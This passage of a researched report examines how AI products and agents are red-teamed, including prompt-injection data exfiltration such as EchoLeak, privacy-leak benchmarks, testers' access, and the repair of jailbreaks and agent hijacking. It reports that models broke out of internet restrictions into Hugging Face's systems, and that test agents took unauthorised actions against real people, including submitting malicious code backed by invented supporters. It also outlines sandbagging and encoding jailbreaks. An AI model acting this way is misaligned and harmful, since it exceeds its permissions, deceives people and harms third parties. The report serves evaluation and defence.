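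A test of the model alone would probably have shown that it sometimes obeys planted instructions, as did every model in Gray Swan's competition, but Microsoft wouldn't have learned whether data could get out of Copilot. Testing each defence separately wouldn't have helped much either. The filter might stop every injection on a standard list, and a list of permitted sites limited to Microsoft's own looks sensible. To find EchoLeak, testers had to attack the finished product by trying to get one particular secret from inside the company to a server outside it.

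Kota (2026), in *How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows*, describes a simple version of that test. The tester puts a harmless instruction in a public document and a made-up secret in a private one, then asks the assistant a question likely to bring up both documents. The product fails if the secret appears in an answer, a link or a message to another program. The secret is like the canary used in memorisation testing, but because the tester plants it in a document instead of the training data, the test works on a finished product and can be repeated whenever the product changes.

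Microsoft had good reason to run something like it, because EchoLeak belonged to a known class of attack, though it was longer and cleverer than earlier examples. In August 2024, the security firm PromptArmor showed that text in a public Slack channel could make Slack's assistant put private information into a link. Slack patched the problem and said it had no evidence that anyone had accessed customer data without permission. Willison writes that he had already seen attacks of this type in a dozen products.

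A canary test would not catch every attack chain of this kind. Its instruction is deliberately simple, so Copilot's filter might have blocked it while letting Aim Labs' email through. Copilot could therefore have passed the test and still been vulnerable, just as a model can pass a fixed list of jailbreaks and still be vulnerable to others.

Copilot failed again in 2026, this time without an attacker. BleepingComputer reported in February that Copilot's chat had been summarising emails marked confidential, even where employers had set rules to keep the assistant away from them. A coding error had let it pick up messages from the drafts and sent-items folders. Microsoft detected the problem on January 21 and began rolling out a fix in early February, but it didn't disclose how many customers were affected. It said nobody gained access to information they weren't already allowed to see, which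 makes this much less serious than EchoLeak.

The error was in the surrounding software, not the model, which summarised what it was given. Only a product test could have found it, but a simple one would have been enough. A tester could have put a labelled email in every folder and asked Copilot about each. Kota recommends a similar test for any privacy setting, such as one that lets users keep their data out of training. The tester should follow the data through every later copy and export to see whether the setting still applies, because an on-screen confirmation isn't enough.

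### Tests of whether agents share too much

An agent can also disclose information it shouldn't when nobody has attacked it and the software works correctly. Suppose a manager asks an agent to tell a client that a meeting has to move, and the calendar shows that a colleague is having chemotherapy that day. The agent needs to pass on the new time, and perhaps that the colleague is unavailable, but a helpful, detailed message might also mention the chemotherapy.

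*PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses contextual integrity to test this. Each case starts with a norm, for example that a doctor shouldn't tell a patient's employer about the patient's illness. The researchers expand the norm into a short story, then into a record of an agent's work so far, including the emails and notes it has read. The model has to take the last step, usually by writing a message. A disclosure counts as a leak if it breaks the original norm.

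GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in 26% of cases and Llama 3 70B in 39%, even when instructed to protect privacy. The same models did much better when asked whether a disclosure would be acceptable. A developer that tests a model's knowledge of privacy with a questionnaire could therefore get a reassuring score for a model that leaks sensitive information when carrying out tasks.

*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lets agents act on working copies of websites for shopping, discussion and software development. It measures data minimisation, the practice of using private information only where the task requires it. Agents built on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude models all used sensitive details unnecessarily. Instructions with worked examples reduced the leaks, which suggests that the models could often identify inappropriate uses but didn't check for them unless prompted.

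Newer tests resemble real products more closely. *Privacy in Action* (2025) runs cases from PrivacyLens with live tools and with agents that talk to each other. It also adds a step in which the model identifies and assesses each flow of information before acting. On the original PrivacyLens cases, this step cut leaks from 33% to 8% for GPT-4o and from 36% to 7% for DeepSeek-R1, without making the agents less helpful.

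*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tests assistants that remember facts about a user from one conversation to the next. It gives a model a detailed profile of an invented person and a series of tasks, each of which requires some of the facts and makes others inappropriate to share. GPT-5 revealed 0.1% of the facts where they didn't belong after one task, 9.6% after 40 tasks, and 25.1% when the researchers ran the same prompts five times each. An assistant that leaks almost nothing in a single test may still leak a good deal about someone who uses it every day. Telling the models to be careful about privacy didn't solve the problem, because they tended to share either everything or nothing.

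Business agents face the same trade-off. In CRMArena-Pro, a 2025 Salesforce AI Research benchmark built around customer records, agents showed almost no awareness of confidentiality. Better instructions helped but often made the agents worse at their work. Oliver Wyman's *A Pragmatic View Of AI Agents In The Enterprise*, which mentions the benchmark, advises companies to develop ways to measure agents' performance before giving them more to do.

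All these rates come from models that have since been replaced, so they don't show how often today's agents leak. They also depend on who wrote the norms. Most people would agree about the chemotherapy, but some offices discuss salaries freely while others treat them as secret. An agent can also get a perfect privacy score by sharing nothing, so a leak rate needs to be reported with a measure of usefulness. These tests mostly leave out attackers, so a good score doesn't mean that an agent would resist hijacking.

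The method will stay useful for longer than the numbers. Kota suggests a version that a company could run on its own agent. The tester asks the agent to summarise a contract in one folder and puts invented records in neighbouring folders, which the agent can open but doesn't need. The tester then makes the instructions ambiguous. The agent should ask before it goes outside the folder, and the company should be able to tell from its logs whether it asked. This test has a clear answer, unlike the question of whether a message seems too revealing.

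### How often failures get past companies' own tests

Companies test the products they build on a model, but these tests can miss failures. For *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), the technology news site VentureBeat surveyed 157 people in June 2026, all at organisations with at least 100 employees. Half said that in the past year their organisation had released an agent or other feature that passed its internal tests and then caused a failure that customers noticed. A quarter said this had happened more than once.

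The 50% appears to be a share of all the organisations surveyed, including the 8% that ran no tests before release. Another 36% reported no such failure and 6% didn't know, which brings the total to 100%. Among the organisations that did test, the share would be about 54%.

Later surveys gave quite different answers. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that in August, 61% of respondents whose organisations test before release had seen a failure of this kind. Kota writes that in October, 42% of those who test said failures had slipped past, and only about half of those failures had reached customers. If that means about half of the organisations, then about 21% would have had a failure that customers noticed, roughly a third of August's figure. Kota nevertheless gives 42% to 52% as the usual range across the surveys, which leaves out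 the August result.

With about 150 respondents, chance can move a result by eight percentage points either way. That could explain the difference between June and August, but not the one between August and October, which may come from changes in the questions or in the kinds of people who replied. VentureBeat recruited its own readers and panel members, who chose whether to take part, so none of the figures represents companies in general. We can reasonably conclude that such failures are common among companies building agents, but not that they are becoming more or less common.

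The 50% also covers failures of every kind, including wrong answers and broken workflows, and VentureBeat doesn't say how many involved private data, so it isn't a rate of leaks. Leaks could be under-reported. In the June survey, 51% of organisations monitored only whether their agents were running, and 23% automatically checked whether the answers were right. An agent that sends a customer's address to the wrong person completes its task quickly and without an error message, so monitoring only whether it is running would show nothing unusual.

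Some companies also let agents change the products themselves. In August, 32% of the organisations that used autonomous agents let some of them make low-risk changes to live systems without human review, and another 24% were working towards it. The combined share was 56%, down from 75% in July, so companies may be growing more cautious, although these were again separate samples. A routine server change set off ChatGPT's leak in 2023, and a change that looks low-risk to whoever approves it may still affect who can see which data.

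### What ordinary security review would have caught

A routine scan would have caught DeepSeek's open database, and a privacy reviewer would very probably have stopped the Grok and ChatGPT share pages. A thorough test of access rules would have been enough to catch Copilot's mishandling of confidential emails. Tests were less likely to catch the caching bug, because it depended on timing and heavy traffic, but engineers knew how to guard against that kind of mistake long before chatbots existed. The same bug in an online shop would have shown customers each other's orders.

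EchoLeak is different because the model changes what the other parts can do. On an ordinary web page, a list of permitted sites is a sound precaution because the page's programmers decide which addresses it loads. Once a model writes part of the page, a stranger's email can influence those addresses. A reviewer who treated Copilot as normal software would have had no reason to worry about this, but the Microsoft red team advises assuming that a model reading untrusted text might output anything. By following that advice and asking where the output would go, a reviewer could have predicted the flaw from the design, even though it appeared only in the combination of model, tools and permissions.

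Agents that share too much are harder to fix because there is no faulty code to find. The agent is allowed to read the calendar and send the message, and its mistake is in what it puts in the message. Testers can estimate how often this happens, and the company can lower the rate or remove some permissions, but it can't patch the problem the way Microsoft patched Copilot.

The model's developer often can't run these tests. If it releases a model in November and a hospital connects that model to its appointment system in March, the combination that might leak didn't exist when the developer tested the model. Only the hospital, or the firm that built its assistant, can plant an invented patient in the records and check whether the assistant reveals the name. Kota advises repeating such a test after any change to the model, the document search or the access rules, but a hospital that rents its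 model from a developer may not control when the model changes.

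## How much time and access testers get

A model's developer chooses the release date, so it decides how long testers have beforehand, and usually what they can see as well.

### From six months to a few days

On April 11, 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time it allowed for testing. Eight people familiar with the process said that staff and outside groups had recently been given only days to assess the company's models, with fewer resources than before, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). OpenAI was about to release o3, a model that reasons before it answers. Testers had six months with GPT-4 but only days with o3, according to *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, The Decoder's summary of the newspaper's report. The sources said OpenAI was hurrying to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI.

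They also described the tests as less thorough. OpenAI had promised to fine-tune its models on specialist data to find out how much they could help a malicious user, for example with biological weapons. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, reported fine-tuning results only for GPT-4o. Some tests also used an earlier version of a model than the one released to the public, which a former technical employee called bad practice.

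OpenAI answered that automated tests had made the work more efficient and that the earlier versions were nearly identical to the final ones. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company balanced speed and thoroughness well. OpenAI also said that no standard requires fine-tuning tests, and that it follows best practice and documents what it does.

In its reply, as The Decoder reports it, OpenAI defends the shorter testing periods and doesn't dispute them, so testing time probably did shrink. Comparing six months with a few days may exaggerate the loss, though, because GPT-4's testers had to invent many of their methods and later testers could rerun them. The complaint about fine-tuning is harder to answer, because tests on a fine-tuned GPT-4o can't show what someone could do by fine-tuning a more capable model.

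For the 2025 release of its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI fine-tuned the models to behave as badly as possible and had outside assessors review the method over several weeks, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). The assessors didn't repeat the experiments, which needed equipment that few organisations outside the big laboratories have, but OpenAI changed its procedure in response to their comments.

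### Testing periods and release dates in 2026

Dates for later models are scarce, partly because evaluators have to keep unreleased models secret. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, gives each one an animal codename such as "playful-panda". Its staff use the codename even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is, according to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026).

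The testing times that are public vary widely. Four private red-teaming organisations had more than a month with GPT-5.6 before its launch in July 2026. SecureBio first got access to GPT-6.2 Astra 22 days before its release. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Claude Fable 5.1, and UK AISI had only a brief first round with Fable 5. At least some outsiders had much longer with OpenAI's 2026 models than the testers in the Financial Times report had with o3. But they may have been the testers who were treated best, since a developer has little reason to publicise a rushed test.

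Meanwhile, companies released new models quickly. Gemini 4 Neon, released on November 18, was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Anthropic released three versions of Fable between June and November.

A company can release models quickly and still test each one at length by testing several at once. This is harder for outside groups, which have fewer people. An evaluator that needed a month for each model would have had to test about two at a time to keep up with Google's autumn releases alone. New versions tend to resemble their predecessors, which saves some work, but Fable 5.1's poor results in Franco's study are a reason to repeat the tests anyway.

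A tester can also lose access altogether. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that UK AISI has no legal power to demand a model and relies on developers' goodwill. The White House's request that OpenAI and Anthropic withhold new models from Britain lasted 17 days. The stated aim was to ensure that American systems were secure before the companies shared them with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Google was releasing a model about every two weeks, so 17 days was longer than the usual gap between its releases.

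### What each kind of access permits

A tester with only the *public interface* that customers use can try known jailbreaks and estimate how often they work on the finished product. But when an attempt fails, the tester often can't tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked the attack, and so doesn't know how the model would respond if someone got past the filter.

A *version without safeguards* lets a tester measure the model's full abilities separately from the effect of its safeguards, as SecureBio did with GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI says that organisations working on cybersecurity and biology tested GPT-5 both with and without its safeguards. OpenAI can also agree to keep no record of what testers send, which matters to a biologist whose questions are sensitive.

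*Reasoning traces* are the steps some models write out before they answer. Testers can read them for signs of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly because it has recognised a test. In ordinary security tests, a trace might also show that a model refused a disguised request because it misunderstood the wording, so a clearer version of the attack could succeed.

Testers who know how the safeguards are designed can target the weak points, as UK AISI's testers did with GPT-5.6. Their attacks show the developer which defences to repair, but the time they take doesn't predict how long a criminal would need.

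Access to training data matters most for privacy, because the standard extraction test compares the model's answers with that data. OpenAI doesn't list training data among the kinds of access it gives outside assessors. More time with the chatbot wouldn't make up for this, because evaluators would still lack the private data they need for the comparison.

According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), most outside evaluators have worked with unreleased versions of a model through a remote connection. They can't see how the developer's staff use the model, or whether anyone responds when a monitor raises an alarm. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several vulnerabilities that the company hadn't known about and that a team testing only the model could not have found.

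Developers have some good reasons to be careful about giving access. Evaluators with deeper access will see trade secrets, sometimes by accident, and they can be hacked too. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key to public models, and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. The theft could have been much more serious if the key had been to an unreleased model without safeguards. Charnock and colleagues argue that these risks favour having evaluators work in the developer's offices, where the company can control the equipment and what leaves the building.

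### Why a test of an early version may not hold

During training, developers regularly save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints. Outside testers usually get one of these, because the final version may not exist until shortly before launch. Further training after the test can change what the model knows, what it refuses and how it responds to a jailbreak.

Refusals can change especially quickly. OpenAI quickly restored the missing refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra, which was welcome, but later training could remove refusals just as fast, perhaps by accident while the developer was trying to make the model less cautious about harmless questions. Two checkpoints can score almost the same on mathematics and coding but differ in what they refuse. OpenAI's assurance that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models would be more persuasive with refusal and jailbreak results for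 both versions.

The equipment around the model may change as well. A tester's connection might have stricter filters than the public one, or none.

One remedy is to repeat the most important tests on the exact version the developer intends to release. To prove that it is the same version, the developer can give an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the weights. Changing any of the weights changes the hash. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes requiring a company to file the hash of a powerful new checkpoint, then wait a fixed number of days before using it, even internally, for anything except safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90.

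A fixed wait would protect testers from a rushed launch, but a hash can't measure how much two versions differ. Under a strict rule, even a trivial correction would restart the wait, so a company might put off small security repairs. The proposal lets an auditor approve early use in an emergency, but someone has to recognise the emergency first.

### Nine days with o3-mini

OpenAI gave researchers at two Spanish universities early access to a beta version of o3-mini. *Early External Safety Testing of OpenAI's o3-mini* (Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues, 2025) describes how they tested it with an automated tool between January 21 and 29, 2025. OpenAI released the model two days later, on January 31.

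The researchers' tool, ASTRAL, uses one language model to write harmful requests and another to judge the replies. The requests covered 14 subjects, including terrorism, self-harm and privacy violations. Each used one of six styles, such as slang or role-play, and one of five kinds of persuasion, such as an appeal to authority. That makes 420 combinations, and the researchers ran 24 requests for each, or 10,080 in total. Of these, 3,780 dated from November 2024. The other 6,300 were new, and the tool searched recent news so that they would mention current events.

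| What happened to the request | Number |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's system blocked it as a policy violation | 4,491 |
| The judge called the reply safe, and nobody checked | 5,438 |
| The judge called the reply unsafe or was unsure, and the researchers checked | 151 |
| Total | 10,080 |

The researchers confirmed that 87 of the 151 replies were unsafe, which is 0.9% of all requests. The blocked requests apparently never reached the model, and among the 5,589 that did, the rate was 1.6%. Arrieta and colleagues acknowledged that they had in effect tested OpenAI's whole system. They didn't know whether the public version would have the same filter, and advised OpenAI to rerun the blocked requests if it didn't.

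The filter also makes it hard to tell how much the model had improved. The tool had counted 215 unsafe replies from GPT-4o to the 3,780 older requests. It counted 49 from o3-mini before the researchers checked them, but the filter had blocked more than half of the 3,780 requests. The researchers hadn't encountered such a filter when they tested other models.

The count of 87 is a minimum because GPT-3.5, an old model by then, judged the replies, and the researchers checked only those it had flagged or marked as uncertain. If about one in 60 of the replies it passed was harmful, the true number would be twice as high. However, 33 of the 87 concerned controversial politics, where people may disagree about what counts as unsafe. The researchers mention a reply that gave arguments for civilian gun ownership, which seemed more objectionable in Spain than it might elsewhere.

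Only two of the 720 requests about privacy drew an unsafe reply from o3-mini, which is mildly encouraging about how it handled people who asked for help invading someone's privacy. The researchers weren't looking for training data, so the result provides no information about what the model had memorised. The tool also didn't build up an attack over a conversation, adapt to refusals or test the model as an agent.

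Even so, a test like this can identify a model with weak safeguards. In *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the same tool sent 1,260 requests to DeepSeek's R1, and almost 12% of the replies were unsafe. DeepSeek could have learned in much less than nine days that its model had a serious problem.

### Can automation make up for shorter tests?

OpenAI's reply to the Financial Times is at least partly right. A program can send thousands of requests overnight and repeat them on every new checkpoint, which no human team could do. It is particularly good at finding the kind of failure that old jailbreaks cause. A developer could run a random search like FAR.AI's in a few days, so six months of testing would be mostly unnecessary for failures like these.

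The argument is weaker for new attacks. UK AISI still found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 after OpenAI's huge automated search. Its experts had both new ideas and inside information, so it's hard to say which explains their success. Either way, more computing time evidently wasn't a substitute for skilled people who had good access.

Somebody also has to interpret the results. Arrieta and colleagues could read 151 replies by hand but not 10,080, so they had to trust the judge on nearly all the rest. Larger tests make this problem worse. When METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in the summer of 2026, they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. Charnock and colleagues report that the agents were often unreliable. Better models may help, but an evaluator then needs evidence that the model doing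 the checking is good at it.

Testers who get a model only a few days before release may find a flaw that the developer has no time to fix. SecureBio sent OpenAI its first findings after four days with GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI needed another week to supply new versions. If SecureBio had received the model five days before launch, it could have found the missing refusals, but OpenAI would have had to either delay the release or launch with a known gap.

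### Evaluators inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to give some outsiders much deeper access. Anthropic announced on October 15 that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it wants evaluators to examine that material and publish their conclusions. Six METR employees have Anthropic equipment and a place to work in its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

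OpenAI followed in mid-November with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

The value of this access to everyone else depends on what the evaluators may publish. The terms vary:

| Evaluator | What it may publish |
|---|---|
| Outside assessors under the contracts OpenAI described in 2025 | Only what OpenAI has reviewed and approved in writing |
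| Embedded assessors at OpenAI, 2026 | Their own findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| METR at Anthropic, 2026 | Its own reports, which Anthropic can't veto but can redact in narrow cases |
| Anthropic's other evaluators, 2026 | Less than METR, under more limited rights |

The 2025 contracts tightly restricted what assessors could disclose. Under the excerpts OpenAI published, everything an assessor learned from an unreleased model was confidential, including the model's outputs. An assessor who thought a launch should wait could tell OpenAI but couldn't warn the public without its permission. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and it approved several that sounded critical, including Apollo Research's report on the o1 model. But readers couldn't know whether it had refused others.

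METR's terms at Anthropic are better on this point because METR can disclose that Anthropic has redacted something and whether METR's conclusions depend on it. Boero (2026) emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic has no veto over the conclusions.

Redactions can still remove much of the evidence behind testers' conclusions. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent from August 12 to October 29 studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators say that they could share their main conclusions but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most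 informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, but readers can't check the redacted evidence and have to trust METR's judgment.

Companies can give outside testers extensive access. In a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from February 16 to March 16, 2026, METR had access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions except what it explicitly notes.

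*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, October 20, 2026) shows why outsiders need to see unpublished evidence. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developer didn't intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and less because of the safeguards and training. METR calls Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubts that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk.

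METR also saw examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and these led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Monitoring matters for jailbreaks too, because companies rely on it to catch attacks that get past their filters. But the review was about misalignment, so it doesn't show how well Anthropic tests for jailbreaks or data leaks.

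None of these evaluators is completely independent. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline and the payment never depends on the result. METR took no money from Anthropic for its autumn study, but it used Anthropic's models for free. Even an unpaid evaluator needs the company to give it access again, which could make it reluctant to publish damaging findings. Charnock and colleagues recommend agreeing on access in advance, keeping evaluators in place continuously, and publishing detailed reports at least quarterly. They also want evaluators to be able to take serious concerns to the company's board or another oversight body, so that they have an option besides staying silent or fighting the company in public.

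### Risks that arise before release

In its guidance *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on October 12, 2026, UK AISI says that some risks now appear while a model is still in development, earlier than any pre-release test, and that rapid progress has outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk. AISI wants to work with developers on technical practices that could later become formal standards, rather than impose requirements. Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, describes the guidance as addressing gaps that appear during training and evaluation.

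During internal testing, OpenAI's models got around restrictions on their internet access and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A test that began a month before public release would have been too late to prevent this. METR and Redwood investigated the incident on site, but they couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, so working on site doesn't guarantee full access.

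Tests can also cause such incidents. In July 2026, UK AISI was measuring how well AI agents could carry out a cyberattack on a simulated network. To make the test realistic, it gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press for its approval, but a human maintainer rejected the code.

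UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm. It stopped the runs within an hour of the first alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier, and nobody had been watching the evaluation live. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests, then added tighter internet controls and real-time monitoring. By October 1 it could resume most of its evaluation work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). For about two months, one of the few government bodies able to run these tests could not run the most realistic ones.

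## What follows when a flaw is found

A test protects people only if the developer acts on the result. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) says the New York Times reported in September 2026 that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the newspaper is right, somebody at OpenAI saw trouble coming early enough to act, but the warnings didn't prevent it.

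A developer can respond to a finding by repairing the model before release, holding it back, limiting who can access it, repairing it after release or withdrawing it. Which of these are possible depends on what failed and how people access the model.

### Repairs between rounds of testing

OpenAI's work with UK AISI in 2025 is a well-documented example of fixing flaws during testing. It began in May and continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. UK AISI looked for universal jailbreaks that would defeat OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. After each round OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and UK AISI attacked them again. The two teams met about once a week.

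OpenAI gave the testers unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and its internal rules on biological misuse. The testers could also read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI switched off some defences so the testers could probe the others separately, and disabled the system that bans suspicious accounts.

UK AISI filed more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, others to correct how it enforced its policies, and others to train its classifiers further. UK AISI also found universal jailbreaks against OpenAI's monitoring system, which OpenAI then used to measure whether the system was improving. Tests of the whole product were especially useful because they exposed configurations in which harmful material could enter or leave without triggering moderation. A better classifier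 might not have fixed this problem if the text never reached it.

According to OpenAI, UK AISI judged the full set of safeguards to be substantially stronger by the end. The testers could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated techniques, and they set off many moderation flags in the process. OpenAI infers that it would probably notice and ban a real attacker before the attack was ready. That seems reasonable for an attacker using one account but less convincing for a group that spreads its attempts over many accounts. OpenAI also doesn't say how many flags it takes to get banned.

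OpenAI doesn't give success rates from before and after the repairs or say how many of the reported flaws it had fixed by each launch. The account is also OpenAI's own, although the UK AI Security Institute publicly welcomed it and sent readers to it, so the institute presumably didn't find it misleading. The work covered only biological misuse, which helps explain how GPT-5 could still give out petrol bomb instructions within a day of its launch, after three months of attack and repair.

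### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent that summer. CAISI used that access to learn how the system was built, but it red-teamed the released product, so the flaws it found don't count as caught before release.

CAISI found two new security vulnerabilities. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have used them to remotely control the computer systems the agent could access in that session and to impersonate the user on other websites they had logged in to. If the user had given the agent access to their email, such an attack would have been a failure of privacy as well as robustness.

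At first the flaws seemed useless to an attacker because of other protections in the product. (CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributes this belief to OpenAI's engineers, but OpenAI's account attributes it to CAISI.) CAISI then got past the protections by combining the two flaws with an agent hijacking attack, and the complete chain worked about half the time. CAISI had used ChatGPT Agent to help find the vulnerabilities.

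OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of CAISI's report. This probably met the looser standard of catching a flaw before anyone uses it to cause harm, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it checked for earlier attacks.

That the flaws were nearly dismissed as minor is at least as instructive as their quick repair. A tester who stopped at the first assessment would have filed two minor bugs, and a busy company might have left them for later. The flaws became urgent only because CAISI's team included people who knew ordinary computer security and people who knew how to hijack agents. A company that splits those skills between two departments could easily log the same two bugs without recognizing their urgency.

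OpenAI's repair blocked only this attack chain. Nobody has found a general fix for hijacking, and NIST notes that participants in Gray Swan's competition hijacked every model they attacked.

### Patching one attack or a whole class

Anthropic had a similar arrangement with the US and UK governments. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it uses to spot jailbreaks. The government teams attacked several versions, some before the release of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and found vulnerabilities both before and after deployment.

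Some of the flaws were simple to repair. The testers found that a false note attached to a request could get it past the classifiers entirely, and Anthropic patched this. But they also developed a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful conversations so that the usual detection methods missed them. Anthropic decided that this attack was one of a class, so it rebuilt the architecture of its safeguards to address the underlying weakness rather than teach the classifiers to recognise that encoding.

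Rebuilding takes longer than patching and may introduce new faults, so a developer with a launch date has good reason to patch. But an attacker can often get past a patch by changing the attack slightly. UK AISI's testers expected this to happen with GPT-5.6. They had already built an automated system, which Anthropic also describes, that improved a weak jailbreak until it became universal. With tools like that, an attacker may need very little time to get around a narrow patch.

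A broad repair also interferes with ordinary use. Users complained when Fable 5's new classifier blocked more of their harmless coding requests. If a repair annoys users enough, the company will come under pressure to loosen it. A developer should therefore test a repair both with attacks and with ordinary requests that it ought to allow.

### Limiting access to Mythos Preview

Some findings have no quick repair. In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, but decided not to make it generally available, citing its "large increase in capabilities" in the system card. Anthropic instead offered the model to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work through a programme called Project Glasswing.

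The model had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in critical infrastructure. Anthropic committed $100 million in usage credits to the programme. It set the price at $25 per million tokens a partner sends to the model and $125 per million tokens the model writes. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the number of organisations using the model grew from roughly 50 to 200, apparently by June.

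Anthropic restricted the Preview because its tests had shown that the model was very good at finding holes in other people's software, and the company wanted stronger safeguards before offering that ability to everyone. It was not reacting to a jailbreak. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company developed the Fable models to release such capabilities more widely. Fable 5 went on general sale in June, about two months after the Preview, so in practice the restriction delayed public access while Anthropic built classifiers and defenders could start repairing their software.

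This is the clearest published case of a leading developer limiting a release because of what its evaluations found, but it is unusual. Anthropic could restrict the model and still sell it, because a model that finds software flaws has an obvious group of customers who can use it for defence. A model that recites strangers' phone numbers has no comparable group of customers.

A restriction also binds only the company that adopts it. Open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by only months on cyber tasks, so a developer that limits a model to trusted partners gives defenders a little time before anyone may be able to download a similar model.

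### What a repair can still reach

A company can repair a hosted model for every user at once, but it may not do so quickly. These are some of the repair times from published cases:

| Flaw | Found before or after release | Time from report to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Missing refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra | Before | About a week |
| Chained flaws in ChatGPT Agent | After | One business day |
| AgentForger, a flaw in OpenAI's agents | After | Four days |
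| EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot | After | About four months |
| Recovery of books from four commercial models | After | Still possible on some after three months |

In June 2026, the security firm Zenity showed that a flaw called AgentForger let an attacker plant a hidden agent with access to apps that the user had already connected. The agent could receive instructions by email and send the results back. Zenity disclosed the flaw to OpenAI on June 4, and OpenAI fixed it on June 8, according to SecurityWeek.

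Five cases are too few for an average, and companies probably publicise fast repairs more readily than slow ones. Still, the order of the cases makes sense. OpenAI could fix ChatGPT Agent and AgentForger in the software around the model. EchoLeak passed through several layers of a product that companies had connected to their own files. In the book study, the text was in the models' weights, where no one can simply delete a passage. A company can filter the output, which leaves the text in place, or train a new model on cleaner data, which is very expensive.

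The developer of an open-weight model can't add a filter to downloaded copies. DeepSeek could publish corrected weights for V4-Pro, but an attacker would keep the old ones. Md Raz, who studies AI and cybersecurity at New York University, told CyberScoop in 2025 that commercial models were getting harder to jailbreak with each release, while the guardrails of open-source models were easier to bypass. That is one researcher's impression, and CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show exceptions, but we would expect this difference if only hosted models kept receiving repairs after launch.

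No repair can make leaked personal data private again, but the harm depends on the data. A company can replace a leaked password or secret key in minutes, and a person can change a phone number with some trouble, but nobody can change a diagnosis. When the data can't be changed, a test is useful only if it finds the leak before a stranger does.

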